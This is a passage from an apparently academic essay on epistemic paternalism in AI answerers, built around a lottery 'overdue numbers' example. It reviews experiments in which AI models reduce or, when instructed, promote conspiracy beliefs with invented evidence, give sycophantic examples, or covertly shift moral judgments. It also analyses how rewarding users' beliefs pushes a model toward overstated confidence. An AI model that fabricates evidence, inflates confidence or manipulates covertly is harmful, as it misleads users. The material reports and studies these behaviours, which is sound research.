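Koralus recognizes that questions can steer people. In one of his examples, a food delivery app asks a hurried customer whether they have seen what is most popular nearby, and fear of missing out leads them to order something they wouldn't choose on reflection. He also accepts that a tutor's own opinions influence which questions the tutor asks. As safeguards, he proposes that the AI must itself be seeking the truth and that its questions should come from communities of inquirers, not a central designer. But he concedes that nobody can fully settle which questions are appropriate, and users have no easy way to see which ones the AI left out.

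The tutor model therefore works best when the questioner is willing to let the student reach a different answer. An AI that asks "how could a ball remember that it wasn't drawn?" already has an answer in mind, so its question is really an assertion. The AI would be more open if it gave its own view when asked and also raised the best question against that view. Trials can test whether a questioning chatbot makes people's beliefs more accurate, but accuracy alone wouldn't show that the conclusions were the users' own.

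### Consent before, after and in theory

Koralus points out that a health agency's warning on a soft drink is very different from a gruesome warning from an assistant you bought. He doubts that anyone would choose to buy an assistant that gave warnings they disliked, but some people would, because they expect to be tempted. An influence that someone has validly agreed to is no longer paternalistic. The difficult cases are those where the agreement conflicts with what the person wants now.

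The classic example of prior consent is Ulysses, who orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs to go to the Sirens. A modern one is GAMSTOP, a British scheme that lets people bar themselves from gambling websites for a fixed period and doesn't let them cancel early. A lottery player could make a similar arrangement with an AI. In January she tells it, "If I ask for overdue numbers, remind me that they aren't due, even if I tell you not to." In March she asks for overdue numbers and adds, "don't lecture me about probability."

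The January instruction has a good claim to override the March one, because she foresaw this refusal and decided in advance how the AI should treat it. But she may have changed her mind since then, and the AI might see the same words in either case. The sailors could tell when they had passed the Sirens, but the AI has no such sign. It would be best for the AI to ask in January how long the instruction should last and how she could cancel it. Asking in March whether it still applies would be less useful, because the question would more or less remind her.

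General consent is weaker. A user may have accepted terms of service that allow the AI to correct errors, or chosen a setting such as "challenge my thinking". People seldom read terms of service, so agreeing to them shows little about what they want. The setting is a real choice, and it gives the AI a good reason to include a correction when the user asks for the list without further instructions. But a later, more specific instruction normally takes priority, just as a patient who has agreed to a course of treatment can still refuse one of the injections.

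Hypothetical consent is what someone would agree to if they were better informed or thinking more clearly. It is a reasonable guide when the person has said nothing. Mill's man on the damaged bridge almost certainly doesn't want to fall into the river, so a bystander who stops him is acting on a wish the man really has. Hypothetical consent is much less persuasive when the person has refused. Perhaps the lottery asker would welcome the correction if they understood probability, but then they wouldn't need it. Bullock's sleeper might also approve of the physics lectures if she understood how interesting physics is. Hypothetical consent is evidence about what is good for someone, but that person hasn't authorised the influence.

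The remaining possibility is that the person will approve afterwards. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggested in 1972 that we can see parents' restrictions as a wager that their children will later recognise the wisdom of them. Later approval is weak support for influencing a competent adult who has refused, because the AI can only predict that approval when it acts, and the influence itself may produce it.

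Suppose an AI corrects 1,000 people, and 100 of the corrections are mistaken. It persuades 70% of people whether it is right or wrong, and everyone it persuades is grateful because they think they have lost a false belief. Seventy people will then be grateful for mistaken corrections, and the rate of gratitude will be the same for good and bad corrections, so gratitude in this example measures only how persuasive the AI is. People the AI left alone might be just as content, since they wouldn't know what they had missed.

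Later approval is better evidence when the person has checked the correction against an independent source, or has rejected it but is still glad to have heard it. A developer could collect such reports and use them to decide how to treat askers who haven't expressed a wish. But reports from other people wouldn't cancel this asker's refusal.

### Verdicts on the lottery list

On Levy's account, even a bare list can convey an opinion through its order, as news programmes do by putting the most important story first. A list that starts with the longest-absent number might suggest that long absences matter. But the asker chose the order, so it conveys the asker's opinion and not the AI's.

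The rearranged list is a harder case for Levy. The longer gaps from earlier years are evidence that the present gaps are normal, so the AI would be giving a reason. But Levy has since accepted that making something stand out can express criticism as well as recommendation, and without an explanation the old gaps might strengthen the asker's belief. A label such as "earlier gaps, for comparison: long absences are normal" could prevent this. The arrangement would then be an open correction that the asker could dispute.

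Neither withholding the list nor lying about it gives the asker a good reason to change their mind. John's argument doesn't justify either, because it is about sound findings that people would wrongly distrust if they saw how scientists work. Here, an AI can show the asker the list and explain in a sentence why it doesn't help in choosing numbers.

McKenna's approach suggests that the AI could improve that sentence by quoting the lottery operator, if the operator's own website states that past draws have no effect on future ones. The asker may trust the operator more than the AI, and that trust would be reasonable here because the operator has little to gain from telling players that their systems don't work.

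Koralus's approach would replace the correction with an offer: "Would you like to see how often last year's most overdue numbers came up in the draws that followed?" The question isn't neutral, because the AI knows roughly what the results will show. But the asker can decline, or accept and judge the real results for themselves. Someone who has refused a lecture has not clearly refused this offer, though repeating it after a "no" would be pestering.

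None of this shows that an AI may correct someone who has clearly refused to hear even one sentence of correction. Levy argues in *Nudges to reason* that any problem with giving people information they don't want applies to open argument as much as to nudges. If so, an open correction is better than a hidden rearrangement, but its openness doesn't justify overriding the refusal. Only consent could justify that, and it would have to be as specific as the January instruction. A general setting or a prediction that the asker will be grateful isn't enough.

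## Whether answering a question can be an interference

The lottery player invited the AI to tell them something by asking for the list of overdue numbers. Nobody invites a judge to hide a criminal record, or a friend to give away the end of a film. So it is reasonable to doubt whether an AI interferes with someone when it simply answers their question.

### Everyday answers

Fabien Medvecky, who wrote the chapter on science communication in Bernal and Axtell's collection, thinks that ordinary answers do interfere and that this is nothing to worry about. Anyone who tells people things chooses what to say and what to leave out, usually with the listener's needs in mind. Kitsik gives the example of a stranger who asks you the time when your watch shows 2:58:40. You will probably say "three o'clock". You have withheld a more exact answer for the stranger's sake, without asking whether they wanted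 it, so all three of Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions seem to hold.

Medvecky concludes that influencing one another's beliefs is mundane and necessary, and that people should distrust speakers who give no thought to what listeners will make of their words, rather than those who do. He traces the usual worry about influence to the assumption, which he rejects, that people can and want to find things out without interference from others.

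He is right that selecting information isn't suspicious in itself. If a doctor read an entire forty-page trial report aloud to a frightened patient, the patient would probably learn nothing from it. But rounding off the time and hiding a criminal record both fit the definition, and the first being harmless is little reason to think the second is. Kitsik draws a more modest lesson from the rounding case and Jackson's example of the book, which is that people don't need consent every time they help someone in a small way.

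Joshi denies that ordinary answers interfere. Someone who summarises a study and highlights the main points leaves readers free to inquire as they see fit. But suppose research too technical for most people to read shows that a vaccine prevents severe illness and that its protection fades within a year. A health agency that wants people to get vaccinated mentions only the first finding. Joshi counts cases like this as interference of the same kind as the judge's. To avoid interfering, the agency must give a representative summary of the evidence. It needn't mention the second finding every time it mentions the first, but it must make the second reasonably easy to find. He admits that some cases are unclear, such as when a finding appears only in footnote 38.

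Unlike Medvecky's argument, Joshi's reply explains why the rounded time and the hidden record differ, but its application to an AI is less clear. A person can get whatever an AI leaves out by asking one more question, which is easier than finding footnote 38. But people ask only about things they suspect exist. Someone who asks an AI about the vaccine and hears only that it prevents severe illness has no particular reason to ask how long the protection lasts, and may never look at another source. The AI can easily fix this by adding that it hasn't covered how long the protection lasts.

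### What the question invites

A question usually invites more than its literal answer. Someone who asks which gate the Rome flight leaves from would want to know if the airline had cancelled it. When the asker hasn't said whether they want to be corrected, a short correction is often just part of a good answer.

The lottery asker still invites the AI to provide the list, but has ruled out one kind of addition to it. Simpson distinguishes interfering with people from assisting them, and holds that consulting people about what they want turns interference into assistance. The lottery asker has already said what they want, so an AI that ignores this is no longer merely assisting. Adding a sentence about probability anyway is an interference, though a very small one. The asker can still collect any information they like, but, as with other unwanted disclosures, they lose a choice about what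 to attend to, and they can't undo having read the sentence.

An asker's refusal to discuss a subject can limit what an AI includes in its answer, but it can't oblige the AI to say anything false. "Which numbers have gone the longest without being drawn?" can be answered truthfully and completely with a list, but "Which numbers are due?" can't, because no number is ever due. Heading the list "Numbers due this week" would assert the mistake, so the AI can head it "Longest since last drawn" and leave the subject there. If the asker then types, "So is 17 more likely to come up on Saturday?", they have reopened the subject, and "No" simply answers their question.

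The bare list also does fairly well by Joshi's standard. A representative summary of the evidence about lottery draws would include the fact that past gaps predict nothing. But he doesn't require a speaker to include everything in every context, as long as the rest is accessible. The asker has probably heard the standard correction, so they know roughly what the answer leaves out and where to find it, unlike the person who asks about the vaccine.

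### Aiming at a belief and foreseeing an effect

The bare list will probably strengthen the asker's belief, and a correction will probably weaken it. An AI may be able to predict both effects, but predicting an effect is different from aiming at it. A dentist foresees that drilling will hurt but doesn't aim at the pain, because the dentist would not have failed at anything if the patient felt nothing.

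We can apply the same test to an answer. Suppose the AI writes that a number's past absence doesn't change its chance in the next draw, and the asker's belief stays the same. The AI has still succeeded if its aim was to state what is accurate and relevant. But if it aimed to lower the asker's confidence, it has failed and has a reason to try something else, such as a stronger claim, a story about a ruined gambler or another reminder next week.

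An AI built only to give accurate and relevant answers lacks the aim that epistemic paternalism requires, even when its answers predictably improve people's beliefs. Similarly, a railway timetable corrects many false beliefs about trains, though nobody designed it to change a particular traveller's mind.

However, this account holds if "relevant" means "bearing on the question this person asked", but if it means "likely to improve this person's beliefs", selecting relevant information serves the paternalist's purpose. In a chapter of the same collection, Marion Vorms describes a similar difficulty for experts who advise courts. They must select the best and most relevant information without encroaching on the decision, and she thinks the boundary between informing and instructing is not fixed.

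The lack of a paternalistic aim doesn't make a reply acceptable either. A pedant who habitually corrects people, even those who have refused correction, ignores their refusal just as much as a well-meaning friend would. Foreseen harm matters too. If the asker has said they will stake their rent on the top six numbers, the accuracy of the list is a poor excuse for sending it without a warning. But whether an answerer has a paternalistic aim does show how they will behave when an honest answer fails to persuade, which is when the asker most needs protection.

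### The developer's purpose

An AI that answers questions may have no aim concerning anyone's beliefs, even though its developer has one. Similarly, a clerk who hands out leaflets about gambling may only want to finish the shift, while the council that printed them wants fewer people to gamble.

In a talk at *AI as a Colleague?*, a 2026 workshop at the University of Bern, doctoral candidate Alina Jacobs distinguished three places where paternalism can arise in AI, according to a summary of the talk. Some AI systems guide people's inquiries without consulting them, to correct biases or improve their beliefs. Developers shape people's beliefs through interface design, data selection and default settings. And researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, presuppose a view of how people's thinking ought to develop and pursue it with little public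 input.

The category of design choices is very broad, because a developer has to choose some data and some default length for answers, just as a speaker has to leave something out. Considering the developer's aim narrows the category. A default length is paternalistic if the developer adopted it because it made users give up false beliefs, but not if the developer chose three short paragraphs to suit phone screens. Alignment research is harder to judge, because even a modest goal contains a view about good thinking. For example, some developers publish rules telling their models to respect users' autonomy, which is a view about how people should form beliefs.

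Jacobs suggests judging AI by criteria from the older debate, such as whether an interference really improves people's beliefs, whether its benefits outweigh its costs, and whether it takes account of the person's needs and abilities. These criteria resemble the tests that Ahlstrom-Vij and Croce proposed for people. Jacobs offers the criteria as examples, so her list may well be incomplete. A complete list would need to include whether the person has refused.

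### Why a target for beliefs rewards overstatement

A developer who wants users to have more accurate beliefs could measure what people believe after reading a model's answers and reward the model for the answers that lead to the most accurate beliefs. The intention is benevolent, but this training can make the model exaggerate.

Suppose the evidence gives a claim a 70% chance of being true. The asker is only 30% confident in it, and she doesn't fully trust the AI, so she moves halfway from her own figure to the one it reports. An honest report of 70% leaves her at 50%, while a report of 100% leaves her at 65%, closer to what the evidence supports. If her final degree of belief is b, her expected squared error is 0.21 + (b − 0.7)². Replacing b with the reported figure gives the expected squared error of the report itself.

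| What the AI reports | Her belief afterwards | Expected squared error of the report | Expected squared error of her belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | none | 0.37 |
| 70%, the honest figure | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Complete certainty | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.2125 |

The honest reply scores better if we judge the AI's report, but the exaggerated one scores better if we judge the belief she ends up with. Because she moves only halfway toward the AI's figure, the AI would have to report 110% to bring her to 70%, so the most it can usefully report is 100%. If she moved 80% of the way, the best report would be 80%. When her belief is what we score, the honest report does best only if she adopts the AI's figure as her own.

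The AI usually can't tell how far a given person will move. If it claims to be certain of something that has a 30% chance of being false, anyone who trusts it completely will have an expected error of 0.30, instead of 0.21 after an honest answer. But if the other askers all move halfway, claiming certainty still gives a lower average error than honesty as long as fewer than about 29% of askers trust the AI completely, even though it harms the people who trust it most.

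Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people simple either-or tasks, such as judging which period a painting came from or whether an online comment was sarcastic. Participants marked their answer and their confidence on a sliding scale, saw advice presented as coming from an AI, and could then change their answer. In early trials they changed it only about half the time. The researchers built a statistical model of how people responded to advice and used it to find the displayed confidence that would make participants' final answers most accurate. The resulting advice always favoured the same option as before, but with more confidence than its accuracy justified.

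People who saw the exaggerated advice generally gave more accurate final answers than people who saw the original advice. When the researchers tried the same adjustment on new participants in Britain, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points more than the original advice did in the painting task, and by 1.7 points more in a task about recognising cities.

Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their method can mislead people and say it isn't suitable for practical use. Their test conditions also favoured the method. The advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, while participants working alone were right 64% to 73% of the time, so deferring more mostly helped them. Nobody told participants which answers were correct, so they had little chance to notice that the confidence was inflated. Regular users of an AI answerer would have that chance, and once they learned that "certain" often meant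 70%, they would discount the word even when the evidence was overwhelming.

Rewarding accurate beliefs doesn't always lead to exaggeration. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to write paragraphs that help a reader make good forecasts. They first collected many of the model's answers to the same question and trained it to express the confidence those answers implied. If 90% of the answers agreed, the model should give that answer with about 90% confidence. Then a reader, or a stand-in for one, used the model's paragraph to estimate the probabilities of possible answers to a related question. The more probability the reader put on the correct answer, the larger the model's reward.

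The reward, like squared error with its sign reversed, was a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. The trained model expressed its confidence much more accurately than models trained only to be factual, and its claims were about as accurate as theirs. The improvement carried over to scientific and medical questions and to writing biographies.

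A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their true confidence. Here the rule scores the reader's forecast, so honesty gives the model that wrote the paragraph the best expected score only if readers take its stated confidence at face value. Band and colleagues define good calibration relative to a particular reader. If they had trained the model on readers who moved only halfway toward its stated confidence, the same rule would have rewarded overstatement, as it does in the example above.

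### Three ways to score an answer

A developer could avoid this problem by scoring only the content of the answer, for accuracy, relevance and honest confidence. An accurate answer can still be useless, though. "Draws are independent and identically distributed" is a correct reply to the lottery player, but it means nothing to someone who has never studied statistics. The developer could fix part of this by asking test readers to restate the answer, without asking whether they believe it. A reader who reports that the AI gives the claim a 70% chance has understood it, even if she stays at 50% herself. But a developer who never looks at beliefs won't learn which of two clear explanations people find convincing, or that a bare list makes many of them more confident in a mistake.

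Scoring the asker's beliefs would reveal these effects but remove the incentive to be honest. It would also give no weight to a refusal. In the example, a person's expected error is 0.37 if the AI leaves her alone and 0.25 if it gives her the honest report against her will, so the AI scores better by ignoring what she said. The developer must also decide which claims are true and which beliefs to measure. If it is wrong about a claim, it will train the model to spread that error, and it will miss any effects on beliefs it doesn't measure.

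A compromise is to score beliefs but forbid falsehood, concealment and overriding a refusal. The model could still learn that comparing lottery balls to coins, which have no memory, persuades more people than a formula. On the invented figures, the ban on exaggeration raises the doubtful asker's expected squared error by 0.0375, and the ban on overriding a refusal raises it by 0.12 for someone who refuses. Many people would think those increases acceptable.

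The greater difficulty is that the model still has the paternalist's aim, and training will reward any way of pursuing it that the rules don't exclude. Suppose the model describes the 70% claim as "very likely" and the asker takes that to mean 85%. She ends up at 57.5%, closer to 70% than the honest figure would have left her. Few checkers would call "very likely" a lie. The model could also mislead through emphasis, for example by putting a caveat at the end of a long answer, which isn't exactly concealment. So the rules would have to cover misleading impressions as well as false statements, and misleading impressions are much harder to detect.

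If someone has clearly refused correction, the compromise and a score for content alone can both lead to the list with an accurate heading, as long as the content score doesn't penalize the missing correction. They differ more for people who have said nothing about correction, because only the compromise gives the model a reason to keep looking for a more persuasive honest answer.

### When the asker doesn't want the context

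Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research discuss how satisfying users can conflict with being epistemically responsible. An AI designed to encourage critical thinking might mention alternative or minority views, and a user might find this irrelevant or pedantic. People's own goals can conflict too, since satisfying their curiosity quickly may keep them from understanding a subject more deeply.

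Marchal and colleagues' main example is a user who wants to explore the theory that the Earth is flat. An AI that followed this preference closely might explain the theory's internal logic, leading supporters and supposed evidence without judging any of it, and so risk making the theory look respectable. They suggest that every AI should refuse some things whatever the user wants, such as inciting violence or creating a clear and immediate danger to public health. In other cases, the AI could by default add the wider considerations as context while leaving the user in control.

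This default suits most people who ask about a flat Earth. An AI can describe the theory without endorsing it, because "Flat-Earthers say that perspective makes ships seem to sink below the horizon" is a true statement about what some people believe. Most curious readers would also like to know that zooming in doesn't bring the hidden part of the hull back into view.

Leaving control with the user presumably means that the AI drops the context if the user declines it. But Marchal and colleagues also propose testing whether an AI supports people's control over their own thinking, partly by asking whether it identified and respectfully challenged false assumptions in the user's message. An AI that sent the lottery player only the list would do badly on that question because it did what the player asked. A developer who adopted both proposals would have to change the test so that an AI doesn't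 lose marks for respecting a refusal.

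## Whether AI correction makes beliefs more accurate

Defenders of epistemic paternalism assume that interfering can make people's beliefs more accurate, and Ahlstrom-Vij's burden-of-proof test requires anyone who interferes to show this. Most of the evidence on whether AI can do so comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. Psychologists had often assumed that people believe these theories because they meet emotional or social needs, and that facts alone would therefore do little to change their minds.

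### Conspiracy believers who talked to an AI

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested that assumption on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The participant and the model then exchanged three rounds of messages over about eight minutes. In the treatment group, the model argued against the theory and answered the evidence the participant had given. In the control group, it discussed an unrelated topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

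Belief fell by about 20% in the treatment group and by 1% to 3% in the control group. In the first of the two experiments, 27% of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers asked these participants again after ten days and after two months and found no significant return toward their earlier beliefs. Even if everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their old belief, the treatment group would still have been 12.7 points lower than the control group.

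Ratings of 15 other conspiracy theories also fell, by 3 points on average, although most of these theories never came up in the conversation. This epistemic spillover is good if those theories are false, but it doesn't answer Joshi's worry that an intervention might damage or prevent true beliefs. Someone who stops believing that officials faked the moon landing might also become too trusting of officials in general, which ratings of popular conspiracy theories wouldn't measure.

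The main result held up in two further experiments with 2,193 people, reported in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). In the second, which used the newer GPT-5.2, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a fall of 1.4 points in a control group that discussed subjects such as cats and dogs.

The averages and spreads reported for the first experiment allow a rough estimate of accuracy. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6, but beliefs also became more spread out, because some people changed their minds completely and others hardly moved. If all the theories were false, the average squared error fell from about 0.67 to 0.54. In the invented court example, withholding a criminal record from a juror who would have treated it as odds of 6 to 1 produced less than half that gain.

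### Which parts of the conversation mattered

Costello and colleagues also removed or changed one feature of the conversation at a time, to find out what the effect depended on.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| Participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants thought of it as a debate | 11.9 |
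| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| AI had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the original. The groups were small enough that the researchers could easily have missed differences of less than about 6 points, so announcing the aim may have weakened the effect. Still, the results are encouraging for Kitsik, who prefers open persuasion, because it worked nearly as well here.

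The version in which the AI only informed people matters for the distinction between aiming at a belief and foreseeing an effect on it. An AI that set out relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, changed beliefs as much as one that was trying to. A developer may therefore get most of the benefit of correction without giving the model the paternalist's aim. (The model still had instructions to supply counterarguments, so it was hardly a neutral reference book.)

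These comparisons also help address the common concern that participants in such experiments may guess what the researchers want and go along with it. If that explained the effect, telling people the AI's purpose should have made the effect larger, but it didn't.

In the second experiment, some participants received a single tailored message instead of a conversation. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a full conversation. Of these designs, the single message is the most similar to an ordinary answer, but a message that responds to a person's stated reasons is still very different from one stock sentence about lottery draws.

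People who had often heard arguments against their theory changed their minds about as much as people who hadn't. People who had found those arguments weak changed less, by roughly 10 points instead of 13 for someone moderately above average in this respect. Perhaps those arguments really were weak, and a better explanation would still have persuaded them. An asker who says "don't lecture me about probability" has probably heard the correction before, but the data only partly support expecting little from repeating it.

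### The same model arguing for the theory

An AI that can talk people out of a false belief may be equally able to talk them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four studies with 3,996 Americans. They recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. In the first study, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that they had trained to drop its safeguards, and they allowed it to invent evidence. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. The difference in size between these two effects could be due to chance.

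One participant in the second study, which used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The participant's confidence rose to 99% after a conversation in which the model made up supporting evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation that rebutted the false claims.

| Model | Fall when arguing against | Rise when arguing for | False claims when arguing for |
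|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 12.1 | 13.6 | 27% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 11.0 | 4.6 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | 82% |

Measured by squared error, raising someone's belief in a false theory hurts accuracy more than lowering it by the same amount helps. For someone who starts at 55% belief, the average in the first study, arguing against the theory cuts squared error by about 0.12, while arguing for it adds about 0.17. An AI that argued for and against false theories with equal skill would have to be on the right side about 59% of the time to leave people's beliefs no less accurate on average. When nobody tells them to lie, current models are right about well-known conspiracy theories far more often than that, but the margin could be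 much smaller on obscure or disputed questions.

Participants had no reliable way to tell which kind of AI they had talked to. In the first study, they rated the misleading AI's arguments 4.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.8 for the AI that argued against the theory. They also found the misleading AI more informative and more collaborative, and about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one. In a pooled analysis later in the paper, the AI that argued against the theories got the better ratings, which conflicts with the paper's abstract, so the ratings are less certain than the changes in belief. Even so, a company that judged its AI's corrections by user satisfaction might prefer inaccurate ones.

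Correction afterwards worked very well. In the first study it lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points below where they started. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. The correction came within minutes, the researchers told people that the first AI had probably given them false claims, and the second AI had read the whole earlier conversation. Someone who picks up a false belief from an AI at home will rarely be corrected under such conditions.

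In the third study, the AI had to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This barely affected its success in arguing against the theories, but it cut the rise in belief when it argued for them by about two-thirds. In some conversations the model was supposed to defend the theory but began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Conversations in which it failed to argue for the theory lowered belief by 14.4 points on average.

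However, belief still rose by 4.6 points, so a developer's ban on falsehood may not be enough to stop a model from misleading people. The model could still emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context, and a case built mostly from true statements can be thoroughly misleading. Even in the first two studies, where the model was free to lie, belief rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate.

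In the fourth study, GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction to promote the theories. It argued against them in most of these conversations, and belief fell by 14 points instead of rising. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 nearly always followed the instruction. The contrast shows that a developer can build a model that resists such instructions, and that several leading developers had not done so at the time, though all four companies have since released newer models.

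That study also asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for one, that proportion rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance. People seem to be more careful about what they pass on than about what they privately come to believe. If so, the shared errors that worry critics of popular AI systems may spread more slowly than changes in private belief suggest, though nobody in the study posted anything.

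An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories in these experiments false and only 2% true, so an AI that argued against everything people told it would have scored almost as well as one that could tell true theories from false ones. Some theories were also hard to classify, such as the claim that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, and a fall in belief in these isn't clearly an improvement. The experiments therefore show that AI can lower belief in claims that researchers have good reason to think false. They provide much less evidence about what would happen if an AI had to decide for itself which of its users' beliefs needed correcting, and this gap matters a great deal for the defenders.

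### Asking questions instead of arguing

Some people prefer to make believers think about their own reasons. In "street epistemology", a questioner asks how someone came to a belief and how reliable that route is, without arguing against the belief. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, tried a chatbot version in a survey of 2,036 Americans. For each person, they picked a conspiracy theory that the person mildly or moderately believed. One group discussed the theory with the chatbot, which asked about their reasons and then their doubts. A second group wrote down their doubts, and a third wrote down their reasons.

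Belief fell in all three groups, with no significant differences between them. The chatbot did no better than a text box, and even listing reasons in favour of a theory seemed to weaken belief in it. But the researchers chose theories that people had rated fairly high, so some ratings would probably have drifted down anyway. The experiment can't separate that drift from the effect of reflection because it had no group that did nothing.

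Another group wrote down their doubts about an ordinary claim about food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and belief in those claims fell about as much. Reflection may therefore produce general doubt rather than accuracy. Suppose a method lowers every belief from 80% to 70%. The squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.49 for a false belief but rises from 0.04 to 0.09 for a true one, so the method helps on average only if more than a quarter of the beliefs it touches are false. It might be safe to assume this about conspiracy theories, but not about most of what people believe.

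Meyer and colleagues found no significant effect among the people most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere, or among those who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate. The first result seems to conflict with the finding that arguments worked even on strong believers. The samples differed, but it is also possible that people with a settled worldview need new facts to change their minds, which questions alone don't supply.

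The results give mixed support to Koralus's view that AI should use questions to help people reach their own conclusions. The chatbot left people to judge for themselves, but nobody measured whether they understood the subject better afterwards.

### Examples that fit the asker's guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied the opposite case, an AI that goes along with what people already think. They gave 557 people a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the hidden rule that the numbers followed. After each of the first two guesses, an AI supplied three more numbers that fit the rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people who try such puzzles guess something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two".

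Each of the five groups used a version of GPT-5.1 with different instructions. One version chose sets of numbers that fitted the participant's guess, so someone who had guessed "going up by two" might see 8-10-12. Another chose sets that followed the rule but contradicted the guess, such as 2-8-14. A third drew sets from a prepared list of random even numbers, and a fourth praised the participant's thinking. The last had no special instructions about which numbers to choose.

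| Version of the AI | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Numbers that broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The group that received praise found the rule 11.8% of the time. The clearest contrast is between the random-number group and the ordinary-model group, which found the rule a fifth as often yet became more confident in its guesses. Some of the other differences in discovery rates are small enough to be due to chance. More people dropped out of the random-number group than any other, which makes its figures slightly less reliable.

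Batista and Griffiths argue that this would happen even to someone who reasons perfectly but doesn't know how the AI picks its examples. Suppose the numbers run up to 20. Then 8 sequences fit "even numbers going up by two", and 1,000 fit "any three even numbers", counting different orders and repeats. If the AI drew at random from the sequences the rule allows, it would produce 8-10-12 with probability 1/8 under the narrow rule and 1/1,000 under the wide one. Someone who sees 8-10-12 and assumes a random draw should therefore multiply the odds of the narrow rule by 125. But if the AI chose 8-10-12 because it fitted the person's guess, it would have done so under either rule, so the example is no evidence for either. If the wide rule were true, a random draw would contradict the narrow guess more than 99% of the time.

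On average, the examples bring such people no closer to the truth, because each person gets evidence for whatever they happened to guess, but each still grows more certain. This result complements Good's theorem, which assumed that people weigh each finding at its true strength. Here they can't, because that strength depends on a selection process they don't see.

Like those examples, the entries in the lottery list are all true and were selected according to the asker's own theory. But the asker knows they requested overdue numbers, whereas the participants had some reason to think the AI's examples were neutral. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against an AI volunteering supporting examples than against it supplying a list on request. The experiment also used an abstract puzzle with nothing at stake, and people may respond differently on subjects they care about.

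This is also the only one of these experiments that tested whether people worked something out, rather than how strongly they believed it. Even in the random group, about 70% failed to find the rule, although their confidence had collapsed. Losing confidence in a wrong answer improves accuracy but can leave someone with no better answer. The same may have happened in the conspiracy experiments. A participant whose belief that the moon landing was faked falls from 80% to 40% may have learned why the shadows in the photographs look as they do, or may only have noticed that the AI had a reply to everything. In *Just the Facts*, people's explanations of why they had changed their minds mostly fit the first possibility, since those who mentioned facts and logic tended to change their minds more. But to find out whether they understood, researchers would have to ask them to explain a new photograph.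 Pritchard, who values understanding above isolated true beliefs, would want that test before calling the correction a success.

### Persuasion without notice

People may also encounter persuasion in conversations where nobody expects it. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, used five AI models to simulate thousands of conversations that began with Reddit questions on topics such as marketing, politics and mental health. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques and detected at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 AI replies, compared with 63% of popular human comments on the same questions.

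The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 69% of the AI replies. Telling someone that lottery draws are independent, and why, would count as persuasion by that standard. Framing, which appeared in 34%, is closer to what Kitsik objects to. Poungpeth and colleagues counted techniques but didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, and they acknowledge that a message may use a technique without being persuasive. When they told the models to be persuasive, framing became more common and invitations to reflect became much rarer. Instructions to persuade apparently make an AI less like the tutor Koralus has in mind.

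*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) gives a more direct case of hidden influence. People rated how immoral an act was on a scale from 1 to 9, then discussed it with a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to act as a neutral ethics coach while secretly pushing low ratings up and high ratings down, partly through questions and comparisons. The changes lasted, but because the direction of the push depended only on where each person started, lasting change isn't by itself a sign of improvement. Likewise, the two-month result for conspiracy theories counts as an improvement because the theories were false, not because the effect lasted.

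In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants consented to the experiment, so they knew they were in one, but they didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. Participants in a study by researchers at the University of Zurich weren't told they were in an experiment at all.

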